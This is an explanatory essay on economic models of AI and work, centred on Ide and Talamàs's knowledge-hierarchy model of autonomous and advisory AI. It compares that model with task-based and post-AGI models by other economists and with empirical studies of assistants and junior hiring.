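# Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs on AI and work, compared with Acemoglu, Autor, Korinek and other economists

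## What Ide and Talamàs's model says about AI and wages

Most of what economists know about automation comes from machines that follow instructions, such as welding robots and payroll programs, whose work someone first had to write down as a series of steps. Current AI systems instead learn patterns from examples, so they can draft, code and give advice, which people learn to do largely through practice. Economists disagree about how far the lessons of earlier automation apply to these systems, and about who ends up richer or poorer if they don't.

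Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, both assistant professors at IESE Business School in Barcelona, model the automation of work that depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by experience and cannot write down as rules. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, starts from the fact that only the people who have this knowledge can apply it, and their hours are limited. Expert time therefore limits what an economy can produce. AI can hold the same kind of know-how and apply it on as many computers as a firm chooses to rent.

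### The knowledge hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs take their model of the firm from the economist Luis Garicano, who in 2000 described companies as knowledge hierarchies. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people. Ide and Talamàs call the first group workers and the second solvers. IESE Business School's *How to understand AI’s potential impact on knowledge jobs* (2024) gives the example of a law firm, where associates handle the fairly routine matters and partners keep their hours for the hardest cases. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said much the same about his own job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

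In the formal model, each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1. Each job comes with a problem whose difficulty is a random number, uniform on [0,1], that nobody knows in advance. A person solves the problem if her knowledge is at least as great as its difficulty, so she solves a share z of the problems she meets. A job produces one unit of output if its problem is solved and nothing otherwise.

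A worker who gets stuck can ask a solver. Each request costs the solver h units of time, with h between 0 and 1, and it costs that much even when the solver turns out not to know the answer either. (Here the tacitness of knowledge enters: nobody can tell beforehand who will be able to help.) A worker with knowledge z gets stuck on a share 1 − z of her jobs and so uses up h(1 − z) of her solver's time. One solver can therefore support

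n(z) = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. When h is 1/2, a solver can look after two people who know nothing, or about eight and a half people with knowledge 0.76.

Firms compete for people, and the wages that result have a definite shape. The more knowledgeable workers end up with the more knowledgeable solvers, because better workers ask less often, which allows a bigger team, and a bigger team is worth most to the solver who knows most. If m is the knowledge of a worker's solver, each worker in the team produces m on average and the solver's pay comes out of that, so the worker earns

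w(z) = m − w(m)/n(z).

Pay rises steeply at the top because a solver's extra knowledge applies to every problem the team sends up. Among solvers, pay therefore rises with knowledge at a rate equal to the size of the team.

Ide and Talamàs draw their diagrams for an economy in which knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h = 1/2. A calculation from their formulas puts the line between workers and solvers before AI at a knowledge level of 0.76, with solvers above it. A person with no knowledge works for a solver right at the line. That solver has two workers, who each produce 0.76 and keep 0.36. The solver gets the rest, about 0.41 from each worker, and earns 0.81 in total. A person with knowledge 1 leads a team of about 8.5 workers and earns 1.58.

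Before AI arrives, everyone in this economy earns more than they would produce by working alone, as long as helping others takes little enough time (h below 3/4 in the uniform case). Ide and Talamàs concentrate on such economies.

### Adding AI

Ide and Talamàs model AI as a technology that turns compute, the computing resources that run trained AI systems, into AI agents. One unit of compute runs one agent, and all agents have the same knowledge, z_AI, which is below 1. Autonomous AI can do anything a person with that knowledge can do, including carrying out work itself, as a co-worker, and giving advice. Non-autonomous AI, which Ide and Talamàs call a co-pilot, can only advise a human who does the work.

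Ide and Talamàs then make two assumptions about quantities. First, compute is plentiful relative to human time, so some agents are left over even after every person who could usefully team up with one has done so. In the uniform example, a little more than two agents per person is enough. Ide and Talamàs defend this assumption by pointing to two centuries of growth in computing power and to AI models that work 10 to 100 times faster than people. Second, compute is scarce relative to production opportunities, the jobs waiting to be attempted, so there is always another job for any agent or person to try, and nobody is unemployed. The results are very different in an extension where compute exceeds the jobs available.

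Together, the two assumptions determine the rental price of an agent. The leftover agents work alone, each solving a share z_AI of its problems and so producing z_AI on average. Firms bid for compute until they make no profit on such an agent, so it rents for z_AI. Since all units of compute are alike, every other agent also rents for z_AI, whatever its role.

Agents can work alone, but AI also makes two new kinds of firm possible. In one, a human solver supervises AI workers. In the other, an AI solver advises human workers. No firm uses AI in both layers, because an AI solver couldn't solve any problem that an AI worker couldn't.

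The wages below are calculated from the model in the same way, for two levels of AI, and rounded to two places. Basic AI is as knowledgeable as people who were workers before it arrived (here 0.425), and advanced AI is as knowledgeable as people who were solvers (here 0.85). At the two ends of the scale, the wages match the diagrams in an earlier draft (Ide and Talamàs 2024) wherever those diagrams give a number.

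| Person's knowledge | No AI | Basic, autonomous | Basic, non-autonomous | Advanced, autonomous | Advanced, non-autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.425 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Total labor income | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

### Autonomous AI

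Basic autonomous AI moves people up the hierarchy. It makes routine work cheap, so firms want more solvers to oversee it, and the most knowledgeable workers become solvers. In the example, the line between workers and solvers was at 0.76 before AI. With AI at 0.425, people above 0.53 are solvers, those between 0.425 and 0.53 work alone, and those below 0.425 remain workers.

Promotion on this scale hurts the people left at the bottom. AI agents are now the most knowledgeable workers, so the best solvers (those above 0.70 in the example) go to work with them. The remaining human workers have to take their problems to newly promoted solvers, who know less than any solver did before, so all of these workers become less productive. The paper calls this the "match" effect. The new solvers also cost less, which partly offsets the loss, and the paper calls this the "share" effect. For a worker who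 knows nothing, the match effect cuts output from 0.76 to 0.53, while the solver's share of it falls from 0.41 to 0.27. The worker's wage therefore drops from 0.36 to 0.27.

For the most knowledgeable people, the same two forces have the opposite net effect. A person with knowledge 1 used to lead 8.5 human workers who each earned 0.81. She now leads about 3.5 AI agents, a smaller and less able team, but each agent costs only 0.425 and her pay rises to 2.00. With advanced AI she leads about 13 agents at 0.85 apiece and again earns 2.00. Her pay is the same because more knowledgeable agents need less help, so she can lead more of them, but she makes less on each, and the two changes cancel exactly. Her wage is 1/h whatever the AI knows, as long as it knows less than she does. Ide and Talamàs prove that the most knowledgeable always gain when h is low enough for everyone to belong to a team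 before AI. When h is higher they can lose, and they do lose once AI knows everything they know.

Advanced autonomous AI moves people in the opposite direction. Advice is now cheap, so the least knowledgeable of the old solvers go back to routine work. In the example, these are the people with knowledge between 0.76 and 0.85. People below about 0.35 take their problems to an AI solver, and those between 0.35 and 0.85 still take theirs to a human. The person with no knowledge gains this time. An AI solver supports two such workers, who produce 0.85 each. The firm pays 0.85 for the AI solver, and the workers split the rest, earning 0.43 each.

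In Ide and Talamàs's proposition, the least knowledgeable people start to gain while AI is still basic, meaning that its knowledge is within the range of those who were workers before AI. In the uniform example, they start to gain when AI reaches about 0.71, just below the line between basic and advanced AI at 0.76. Ide and Talamàs put it more simply in the paper's introduction, where they say roughly that basic AI hurts the least knowledgeable and advanced AI helps them.

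A person whose knowledge equals the AI's always loses. Before AI, she earned more than she could produce alone. Afterwards, a firm can rent an exact substitute for z_AI, so her wage falls to z_AI. For somebody at 0.85, autonomous AI of the same level lowers the wage from 1.00 to 0.85. People with similar knowledge also lose, so any winners are at the two ends of the scale. In the example, the losers are everyone below about 0.61 with basic AI, and people between about 0.63 and 0.95 with advanced AI. The 2024 draft puts the basic AI boundary at 0.48, but that figure doesn't follow from its own formulas.

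Total labor income, the sum of what humans earn for work, nevertheless goes up. The proof, in the 2024 draft, starts from a hypothetical case in which every AI agent works alone. Humans would then work and earn exactly as before, and the owners of compute would collect z_AI per unit. In the actual outcome, the owners still collect z_AI per unit, but output is higher because some agents and people produce more together than apart. The extra output therefore goes to wages.

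Total labor income can rise even when the typical worker's pay falls, as happens with basic AI in the example. Basic AI raises total labor income by about 10 percent, but roughly three in five people see their pay fall. Advanced AI raises it by about 3 percent and leaves about a third of people worse off.

AI also changes the number and size of firms. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a population of 100 million forms 23.6 million two-layer firms before AI, 46.7 million with basic AI and 29.3 million with advanced AI. Basic AI eliminates the largest teams and creates many small, less productive firms run by the newly promoted solvers. Advanced AI makes both the smallest and the largest firms bigger. If it is knowledgeable enough, the very largest firms each consist of one human managing AI agents, an example of what other economists have called "scale without mass".

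### AI that can only advise

In the model, if AI cannot do the work itself, because the technology is not good enough or a regulator forbids it, it can only advise people. The compute left over from advising sits idle, which drives the rental price of compute to zero and makes AI's advice free.

Free AI advice helps the least knowledgeable workers most. A worker who relies on an AI solver produces z_AI and, because the AI is free, keeps all of it. The person at 0 therefore earns 0.43 with basic AI and 0.85 with advanced AI, in each case more than she earned before and more than she would earn with autonomous AI of the same level. She also faces no competition from AI agents for routine work. If the AI is so limited that following its advice would yield less than the lowest wage before AI (0.36 in the example), nobody uses it and nothing changes.

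Some people who know less than the AI won't consult it, even when it is free. Firms in the model have two layers, so a worker can pass a problem up only once. A worker who knows nearly as much as the AI would seldom learn anything from it, so she does better with a human who knows more. When the AI's knowledge level is 0.425, only people below about 0.10 rely on its advice. When it is 0.85, people up to about 0.73 do, and they all earn 0.85.

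An AI of this kind competes with experts in giving advice but cannot do any routine work for them. The most knowledgeable person, at 1, earns 1.58 with no AI, 1.56 with the basic version and 1.24 with the advanced one. Ide and Talamàs note that with other parameter values the most knowledgeable can gain a little. They prove in general that people at the top do at least as well with autonomous AI as with non-autonomous AI, and that the reverse holds for people at the bottom.

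In slides for a talk at the Banco de España in November 2025, Ide and Talamàs summed this up by saying that autonomous AI increases labor income inequality and non-autonomous AI reduces it. In the example, the person at the top earns 4.4 times as much as the person at the bottom before AI. That ratio rises to 7.5 with basic autonomous AI, but only to 4.7 with advanced autonomous AI. It falls to 3.7 with basic non-autonomous AI and to about 1.5 with advanced non-autonomous AI.

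Total output is always higher with autonomous AI because no compute stands idle, but workers as a group don't always earn more. In the example, they earn 0.76 with basic AI if it is autonomous and 0.70 if it is not. With advanced AI, they earn 0.71 if it is autonomous and 0.87 if it is not, and the additional output of the autonomous economy goes to the owners of compute. Ide and Talamàs conclude from their findings on output and inequality that regulating autonomy involves a trade-off. They also suggest that the difference between autonomous and non-autonomous AI may explain why some studies find that AI helps novices most while others find that it favors experts.

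### What the model holds fixed

These results depend on some deliberate simplifications, one of which is that there is only one AI. Ide and Talamàs justify this on the grounds that anyone can rent compute and run any model on it, so if two models need about the same amount, all of it will go to the better one. A weaker model stays in use only if it is much cheaper to run, as small versions of commercial models are. An hour of a novice's time, by contrast, cannot be switched over to an expert's brain, so Ide and Talamàs argue that adding AI agents is not like adding people to the labor force.

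Firms in the model have at most two layers, while real firms often have many. Ide and Talamàs report that the conditions under which the least and the most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI also hold in firms with more layers. But workers with middling knowledge may not be reluctant to consult free AI in such firms, as they are in the two-layer model. If problems could be passed up any number of times and asking cost the worker nothing, everyone who knew less than the AI would consult it first.

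The model also keeps each person's knowledge, z, fixed, which is perhaps its hardest simplification to accept. In the 2024 draft, Ide and Talamàs acknowledge that AI tutoring could make knowledge easier to acquire, but they leave this out of the model. They also mention lawyers who worry that juniors learn less once AI does the document review, which the model doesn't include either. When basic AI arrives in the example, gains begin at a knowledge level of about 0.61, and a person who starts below that level can't reach it by studying.

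## How the model differs from Acemoglu's and Autor's, and what the evidence shows

Most economists study automation by asking which tasks machines take over from people. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo built the best-known version of this approach, the task-based model. In their model, production is a set of tasks, and firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

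### Acemoglu's case for modest gains

In the task-based model, automation means that machines become cheaper than people for some tasks that people used to do. This affects the demand for labor in three ways. People lose the automated tasks, which is the displacement effect. Production also gets cheaper, so firms expand and need more people for the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. Finally, firms create new tasks in which people have the advantage, partly because automation holds wages down, which makes it worthwhile to find new uses for human work. Whether wages rise or fall depends on the balance of these effects.

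Displacement can be large even when the productivity effect is small. Suppose a firm pays $100 in wages for a task and a machine can do it for $95. The firm switches, and the worker loses $100, but the economy saves only $5. If the machine cost $20, the worker would lose just as much, but the $80 saved would create far more demand for other work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports Acemoglu's view in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that even widespread automation raises productivity only slightly unless the machines are much cheaper or better than people.

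Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, turned this reasoning into a number. He used Hulten's theorem, by which the productivity gain from improving some tasks is roughly

gain = (those tasks' share of GDP) × (average cost saving on them).

According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu relied on earlier estimates that AI could replace or assist people in nearly 20 percent of US tasks, but that firms could profitably use it in only about a quarter of these, or 5 percent of all tasks. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) gives his result as a rise of less than 0.66 percent over ten years in total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. A rise of 0.66 percent from 5 percent of tasks implies a cost saving of about 13 percent on those tasks.

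Acemoglu's inputs are open to dispute. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) puts the share of labor income exposed to AI at 40 percent, almost twice his figure. He also took his cost savings from early experiments with assistants, which are weak evidence of what agents can save. But his formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling the share of tasks only doubles the gain, to a little over 1 percent. A very large gain would require AI to do a large part of all work at far lower cost. Acemoglu accepts this, and told Lichtenberg that such a gain would take something close to AGI.

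His view has shifted somewhat in recent statements. In June 2026 he still expected a gain of about 0.55 percent over ten years. A month later, he said that the recent acceleration in AI had surprised him, and that AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of tasks and jobs within ten years (Guggenheim 2026, *AI's Economic Reckoning*). But he called it unrealistic to expect agents to do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years.

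Acemoglu expects slow change mainly because firms take a long time to absorb new technology. In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he recalls Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program that could transcribe speech with 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Most consumers didn't benefit for another two decades because of takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. He estimates that AI could fully replace less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years, a narrower measure than the 10 percent of tasks and jobs that it could do.

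He is more worried about jobs than these figures may suggest. *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026), a summary of a *60 Minutes* newsletter, lists him among economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade on the present course. In a task-based model, small gains can accompany large job losses, because a machine that saves $5 displaces the worker just as fully as one that saves $80.

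Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks that larger gains have already begun. He argues that each worker must have produced more in 2025, because US statisticians cut their count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing (Fortune, 2026). In the same article, the economist Torsten Slok sees no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. Brynjolfsson's argument doesn't refute Acemoglu's estimate, because one year of productivity data can't show how much of a change is due to AI, and the estimate covers a decade.

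### Autor on the value of expertise

David Autor, also at MIT, largely agrees with Ide and Talamàs about what is new in AI. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, a 2024 paper that they quote at length, he singles out AI's ability to master tasks that need tacit knowledge. He is hopeful that if AI can supply part of an expert's judgment, people with moderate training could take on work that now requires much more training. One of his examples is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe, which only doctors could once do.

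In the later *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Neil Thompson, also of MIT, explain why such a change may help some people at others' expense. They compare two kinds of clerk whose jobs looked equally likely to disappear 40 years ago. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and employment fell by 32 percent while wages rose by 39 percent. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the harder tasks of tracking and pricing, leaving counting and stocking. More people could do that work, so employment grew by 175 percent and wages fell by 13 percent.

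Autor and Thompson conclude that automation's effects on workers depend on which tasks machines take, as well as how many. Losing tasks reduces demand for workers, which lowers both wages and employment. A change in the expertise a job requires alters the supply of qualified people, which moves wages and employment in opposite directions. A task can also be expert in one job and inexpert in another. Proofreading is a side task for a professor but a skilled one for an editorial assistant, so the same software can help the professor and harm the assistant.

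They tested this on 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018, counting a task as expert if describing it takes specialized, uncommon words. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent, whether the occupation gained or lost tasks overall. This is good evidence about the computer era, but most of the work automated in those years was work that people could write down as rules, so applying the result to AI is an extrapolation.

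The framework also implies a drawback to Autor's earlier hope that AI would let nurses do more of what doctors do. As with the inventory clerks, more people could do the work, but those who already do it would probably earn less.

### What changes when people have to ask

In both Acemoglu's and Autor's accounts, firms already know who can do each task, so assigning tasks uses no time or other resources. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a worker who gets stuck must ask to find out who can help, which takes up a solver's time. Ide and Talamàs argue that this makes firms central to knowledge work, and that traditional models of automation often leave out their role.

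In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI can change a person's wage without taking any of her tasks. For example, basic autonomous AI draws the best solvers away from the least knowledgeable workers, who become less productive as a result. Task-based models also have indirect losses, but in those models wages fall because people who lose their tasks compete for the ones that are left.

The models can also give different predictions about how many people do expert work. When software removed the simple part of the accounting clerk's job, fewer people could do the rest. In Ide and Talamàs's worked example, the share of people who are solvers rises from about 24 percent to 47 percent when basic autonomous AI takes over routine work. An occupation isn't the same as a role in a firm, so both could happen at once. Still, someone who expects AI to make expert jobs scarcer and more exclusive will plan differently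 from someone who expects many promotions.

Ide and Talamàs also contrast AI with robots. A robot is built for a particular place, so old and new ones operate side by side for years, whereas all compute can switch to a better AI model at once.

They add that the same AI can have opposite effects in different countries. People need more knowledge to become solvers in countries where others know more or communication is easier. The same AI system could therefore count as basic in a rich country and move people up into problem-solving, but count as advanced in a poorer one and move people down into routine work.

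The hierarchy model leaves out much that the task-based approach captures. Every job in it draws on one scale of knowledge, and nobody invents a new occupation. Autor and Thompson note that US statistical agencies did not recognize "web designer" as a job before 1990 or "data scientist" before 2018. They admit that new expertise usually benefits people other than those whose expertise lost its value, but it still affects the total demand for human work. The task-based approach is also easier to measure. Economists can estimate what share of tasks AI can do, but no survey measures how much of a solver's time each question takes.

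The Carnegie Endowment sorts people in the debate over AI and jobs by how soon they expect AI to reliably complete many work tasks and how strongly they expect new jobs to appear. It puts Acemoglu among "the patient" and Autor among "the excited". Ide and Talamàs don't fit easily into these categories because they mainly ask who will work with whom.

Much of the engagement with Ide and Talamàs's model so far has come from economists close to this line of research. They credit Garicano's suggestions with shaping the paper's presentation, and he discussed the model at the Banco de España in November 2025, using its structure to ask what happens when compute becomes free. The economics index IDEAS lists only four works that cite the paper's preprint. One is *Transformative AI and Firms*, which Talamàs wrote with Aaron Chatterji and Daniel Rock. Sharique Hasan, Alexander Oettl and Sampsa Samila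 wrote another, on the design of organizations. Eric Gao's is about the choice between artificial and human intelligence, and the one by Fasheng Xu and colleagues is about the economics of foundation models. The count leaves out citations of the journal version, and citing the paper doesn't imply agreeing with it.

Acemoglu has questioned the idea of AI as a co-worker. The Stone Center's *AI Agents Are Not Your Coworkers* quotes him calling the marketing of agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition" and saying that developers should instead design them to improve human capabilities. He was talking about the industry, but his criticism is also relevant to Ide and Talamàs's main case, autonomous AI. His work with Autor and Simon Johnson is closer to Ide and Talamàs's co-pilot case. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that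 firms and developers underuse AI as a collaborator that extends human judgment and helps people learn faster.

### Who gains from assistants

Ide and Talamàs predict that AI which only advises will help the least knowledgeable workers most. Experiments with AI assistants mostly support this. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, lists several, starting with a study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,179 customer-support workers at a large company. The company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Staff received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those with and without it. Problems solved per hour rose by 14 percent on average and by about a third for novices, with little change for the most experienced.

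Kevin Zheyuan Cui and co-authors combined field experiments on 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Those who used an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error is 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced developers adopted the assistant more often and gained more from it.

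The pattern also appears in very different kinds of work. When AI helped taxi drivers spend less time looking for passengers, only the less skilled drivers gained, and the skill gap narrowed by 14 percent. Among consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who performed below the median improved by 43 percent with GPT-4. In another experiment, which Ide and Talamàs cite, people guessed from photographs whether someone was over 21, and AI again helped the less able most.

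These results fit the model, but other explanations predict them too. A beginner has more to learn than an expert does from any good source of advice, whether or not firms are organized as knowledge hierarchies, and Autor's 2024 argument implies the same results. The studies also measure how much people produce in a given job, while Ide and Talamàs predict pay once every firm has adjusted. The studies therefore can't show whether experts lose income because advice has become free.

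### Agents and entry-level jobs

Ide and Talamàs's evidence on autonomous AI comes from hiring data. Berger and co-authors (2024) found in job postings collected by the firm LinkUp that openings for white-collar jobs requiring little knowledge, such as entry-level office work, fell markedly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Openings for jobs requiring much knowledge, such as executive positions, rose. Ide and Talamàs infer that firms see generative AI more as a basic co-worker than as a co-pilot. But the ChatGPT of 2022 answered questions and drafted text on request, and could do little on its own. Employers may have been reacting to what they expected AI to become, or to something else.

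Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a similar split in payroll records. Their main result, as Hamel and Zanini (2026) report in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, was that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations such as software engineering and customer service fell by 16 percent between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it. This is close to Ide and Talamàs's distinction between co-workers and co-pilots, though the data describe how people use AI, not whether it can act alone.

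Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum followed about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms through résumés and job postings. At firms that adopted generative AI, junior employment fell, mainly because the firms hired fewer people. These firms also promoted more of their existing staff. Of the results in the employment studies, this rise is the closest to the promotions that Ide and Talamàs expect from basic autonomous AI. But a firm that has stopped hiring juniors may have other reasons to promote the ones it has.

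The baseline model does not predict the fall in junior employment itself. Everyone in the model has a job, and the least knowledgeable people lose pay but stay employed. One could reconcile the model with the fall by assuming that employers find it hard to cut starting salaries and so hire fewer beginners, but the baseline model does not include that assumption.

It is also unclear whether AI caused the fall. Hamel and Zanini cite a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that entry-level hiring in exposed jobs began to weaken before ChatGPT came out. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in an article on interest.co.nz, reject the forecasts of small productivity gains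 and of job losses.

Suproteem Sarkar's 2025 study of Cursor, a coding tool that offers both autocomplete and an agent that writes and edits code by itself, provides more direct evidence on agents. Companies merged about 39 percent more code changes after the agent became the default. More experienced developers accepted the agent's work more often, while junior developers leaned more toward autocomplete. Ide and Talamàs would expect this pattern, and the study compares the two kinds of AI within the same product. But experienced developers may accept more of the agent's code without gaining more from it, and the study doesn't measure wages.

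IESE Insight's *Is AI already transforming the economy?* reports that Talamàs considers it too early to say what AI is doing to the labor market, particularly for junior workers. After a two-day conference on the economics of AI in Barcelona in June 2026, he said that some studies find a decline in junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, while others find no significant difference between people who use AI and people who don't.

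### What a test would need

Ide and Talamàs suggest that autonomy explains why AI assistants seem to help beginners while hiring data seem to show AI favoring experts. But the two groups of studies also differ in many other ways. The assistant experiments mostly compare people doing the same work with and without AI over a short period. The hiring studies compare occupations or firms over years in which interest rates and the demand for technology staff also changed. A better test would give similar firms AI of similar ability, let it act alone in some firms and only advise in others, and then track pay at every level of experience.

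It would also need to record who helps whom. In the basic autonomous case, the least knowledgeable workers lose because of a change in who solves the problems they can't, and neither payroll records nor job postings show whom a junior employee asks when she is stuck. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2024 study by Matthew Beane and Callen Anthony, who found that junior analysts in investment banks were growing more distant from senior partners as AI took over work that had involved the juniors. They also cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers said that AI had freed juniors for more complex work. Both findings fit the model, but Ide and Talamàs call this evidence anecdotal, and neither study measures the effect on wages.

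Researchers also have to measure AI's level of knowledge separately. In the model, autonomous AI harms the least knowledgeable people when it is basic enough and helps them when it is advanced. Unless researchers establish beforehand which kind they are studying, they can interpret either result as fitting the model. This gets harder as AI improves, because a study that covers several years may include both kinds.

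Ide and Talamàs have not yet estimated how large their model's effects would be. The values in their examples make the diagrams clear but don't describe any actual economy. To estimate how much output a country would lose by limiting AI's autonomy, or how much inequality it would avoid, they would need to know how knowledge is distributed, how much time a question takes, and how AI's knowledge compares with people's on the same scale. In the published paper, they leave that calculation to future research.

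## Whether human work keeps its value after AGI

The results so far mostly concern AI that still fails at some problems. AI companies are aiming for AGI, which would perform at a high level in every kind of knowledge. Economists who have modeled that case disagree about whether wages would rise or fall. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, because people can earn more even as labor's share of income shrinks to very little.

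### The case for falling wages

Brynjolfsson gave an early warning in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that developers who focus too much on human-like machines will build substitutes for workers and make human skills less valuable. He would rather they worked on tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people. Ide and Talamàs (2026) quote his warning in *The Turing Valley* and set out to examine it.

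Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. But if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment so much that too many people compete for the remaining tasks. In slides for a talk at the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek explained that labor was the bottleneck in the industrial age because investment could produce more machines but not more workers. With AGI, investment can reproduce labor too.

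Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages but not about the labor share. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and assumes compute keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy or advancing science, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Compute is eventually used for all such work, although people may still do some of it too. Other work, such as hospitality and the arts, is supplementary. Growth doesn't depend on it, and some of it may be left to people.

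In the long run, a person who competes with AI earns

wage = (compute needed to do her work) × (what a unit of compute produces elsewhere).

Suppose an hour of an engineer's work would take 10 units of compute, each of which could produce $4 of output elsewhere. She earns $40 an hour because hiring her frees those 10 units for other uses. If the economy later has a thousand times as much compute, it produces roughly a thousand times as much, but she still earns $40 an hour. The same limit applies to people in the supplementary jobs that firms have not automated, because firms would automate those jobs too if the workers cost more than the compute needed to replace them.

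Labor's share of income therefore falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains could together perform at most about 10^28, a negligible fraction of that.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy already employs people where they add the most, so together they must earn at least that much outside the zone. Many individuals can still lose, as with Ide and Talamàs's result on total labor income. The argument fails if the AGI economy can outbid workers for land or energy they need. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, but Korinek and Suh warn that scarce factors of production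 that nobody can reproduce may make the fall in wages worse.

Restrepo's result is compatible with a wage collapse because he compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. During the transition, wages can climb well above that level, because people with skills that AI still lacks become very valuable. If AI then learns the last task that a group of workers can do, their wages drop suddenly to the cost of the compute that could replace them, which can still be higher than what they earned at the start.

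Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo forecasts most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. In the paper, he more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Even then, the people doing that work would have steady jobs, but their wages would not rise.

### Genius on Demand

Three economists at the University of Toronto ask which work would be left for people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, place all questions on a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. Routine workers, such as medical residents who apply standard diagnoses, extrapolate from the known answer, and they become less reliable the further they go. Geniuses, such as specialists who diagnose unusual cases, work out each answer afresh, at a cost that grows with distance. At distance d from the known answer,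 their work is worth

- 1 − d/q for a routine worker
- 1 − ηd² for a genius

where q is the distance at which a routine worker's answer stops being useful, and η measures how costly it is to create new knowledge. AI geniuses follow the second formula with an η at least as high as the human one, but their supply is unlimited.

In the short run, routine workers keep answering the same questions. AI takes over the less novel questions that human geniuses used to answer, along with questions that nobody had time to answer. Human geniuses focus on the most novel of their old questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, managers reassign all the work. Human geniuses answer the questions furthest from existing knowledge, and AI may take over all the routine work.

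Agrawal and colleagues say in their abstract that AI may displace all routine workers if it comes close to human geniuses in efficiency, but the exact condition in their model is much easier to meet. AI displaces every routine worker if its η is at most 1/q², where q is the distance up to which routine workers are useful. This threshold depends on how far routine workers can extrapolate, not on the η of human geniuses. Suppose that q is 0.25 and that η is 2 for human geniuses and 8 for AI. At a distance of 0.2, a routine worker's answer is worth 0.20, the AI's 0.68 and the human genius's 0.92. The AI replaces all routine workers even though its η is four times that of human geniuses, and it would still do so if its η were eight times theirs.

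*Genius on Demand* cites Ide and Talamàs's work on the knowledge economy as the closest to its own. But in its model, everyone starts from the same public knowledge and uses it differently. A manager can see how novel each question is and sends it straight to the right kind of worker, so workers don't have to ask around for help. Nobody pays a wage or rents compute, so the model can show who does the work but not what they earn. It also combines a fixed range of questions with an unlimited supply of AI, so using AI for routine work doesn't take it away from other work. In Ide and Talamàs's main case, an AI agent always has another job it could do, and a firm must pay for its time.

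### The Turing Valley

The one-dimensional model can't represent jagged AI, which is better than people at some kinds of knowledge and worse at others. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs therefore give each problem two dimensions of difficulty, and solving it takes enough knowledge in both. To keep the model manageable, they assume that all humans have the same knowledge, so it shows what happens to the general level of wages but not to inequality.

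The results depend on how people and AI share knowledge. With additive communication, they can share only complete solutions, so a team can solve a problem only if one of them could have solved it alone. With superadditive communication, they can combine partial solutions. Suppose a contract requires knowledge of both tax law and the client's business, and the AI has only the tax knowledge while the lawyer has only the business knowledge. They can finish the contract together only if communication is superadditive.

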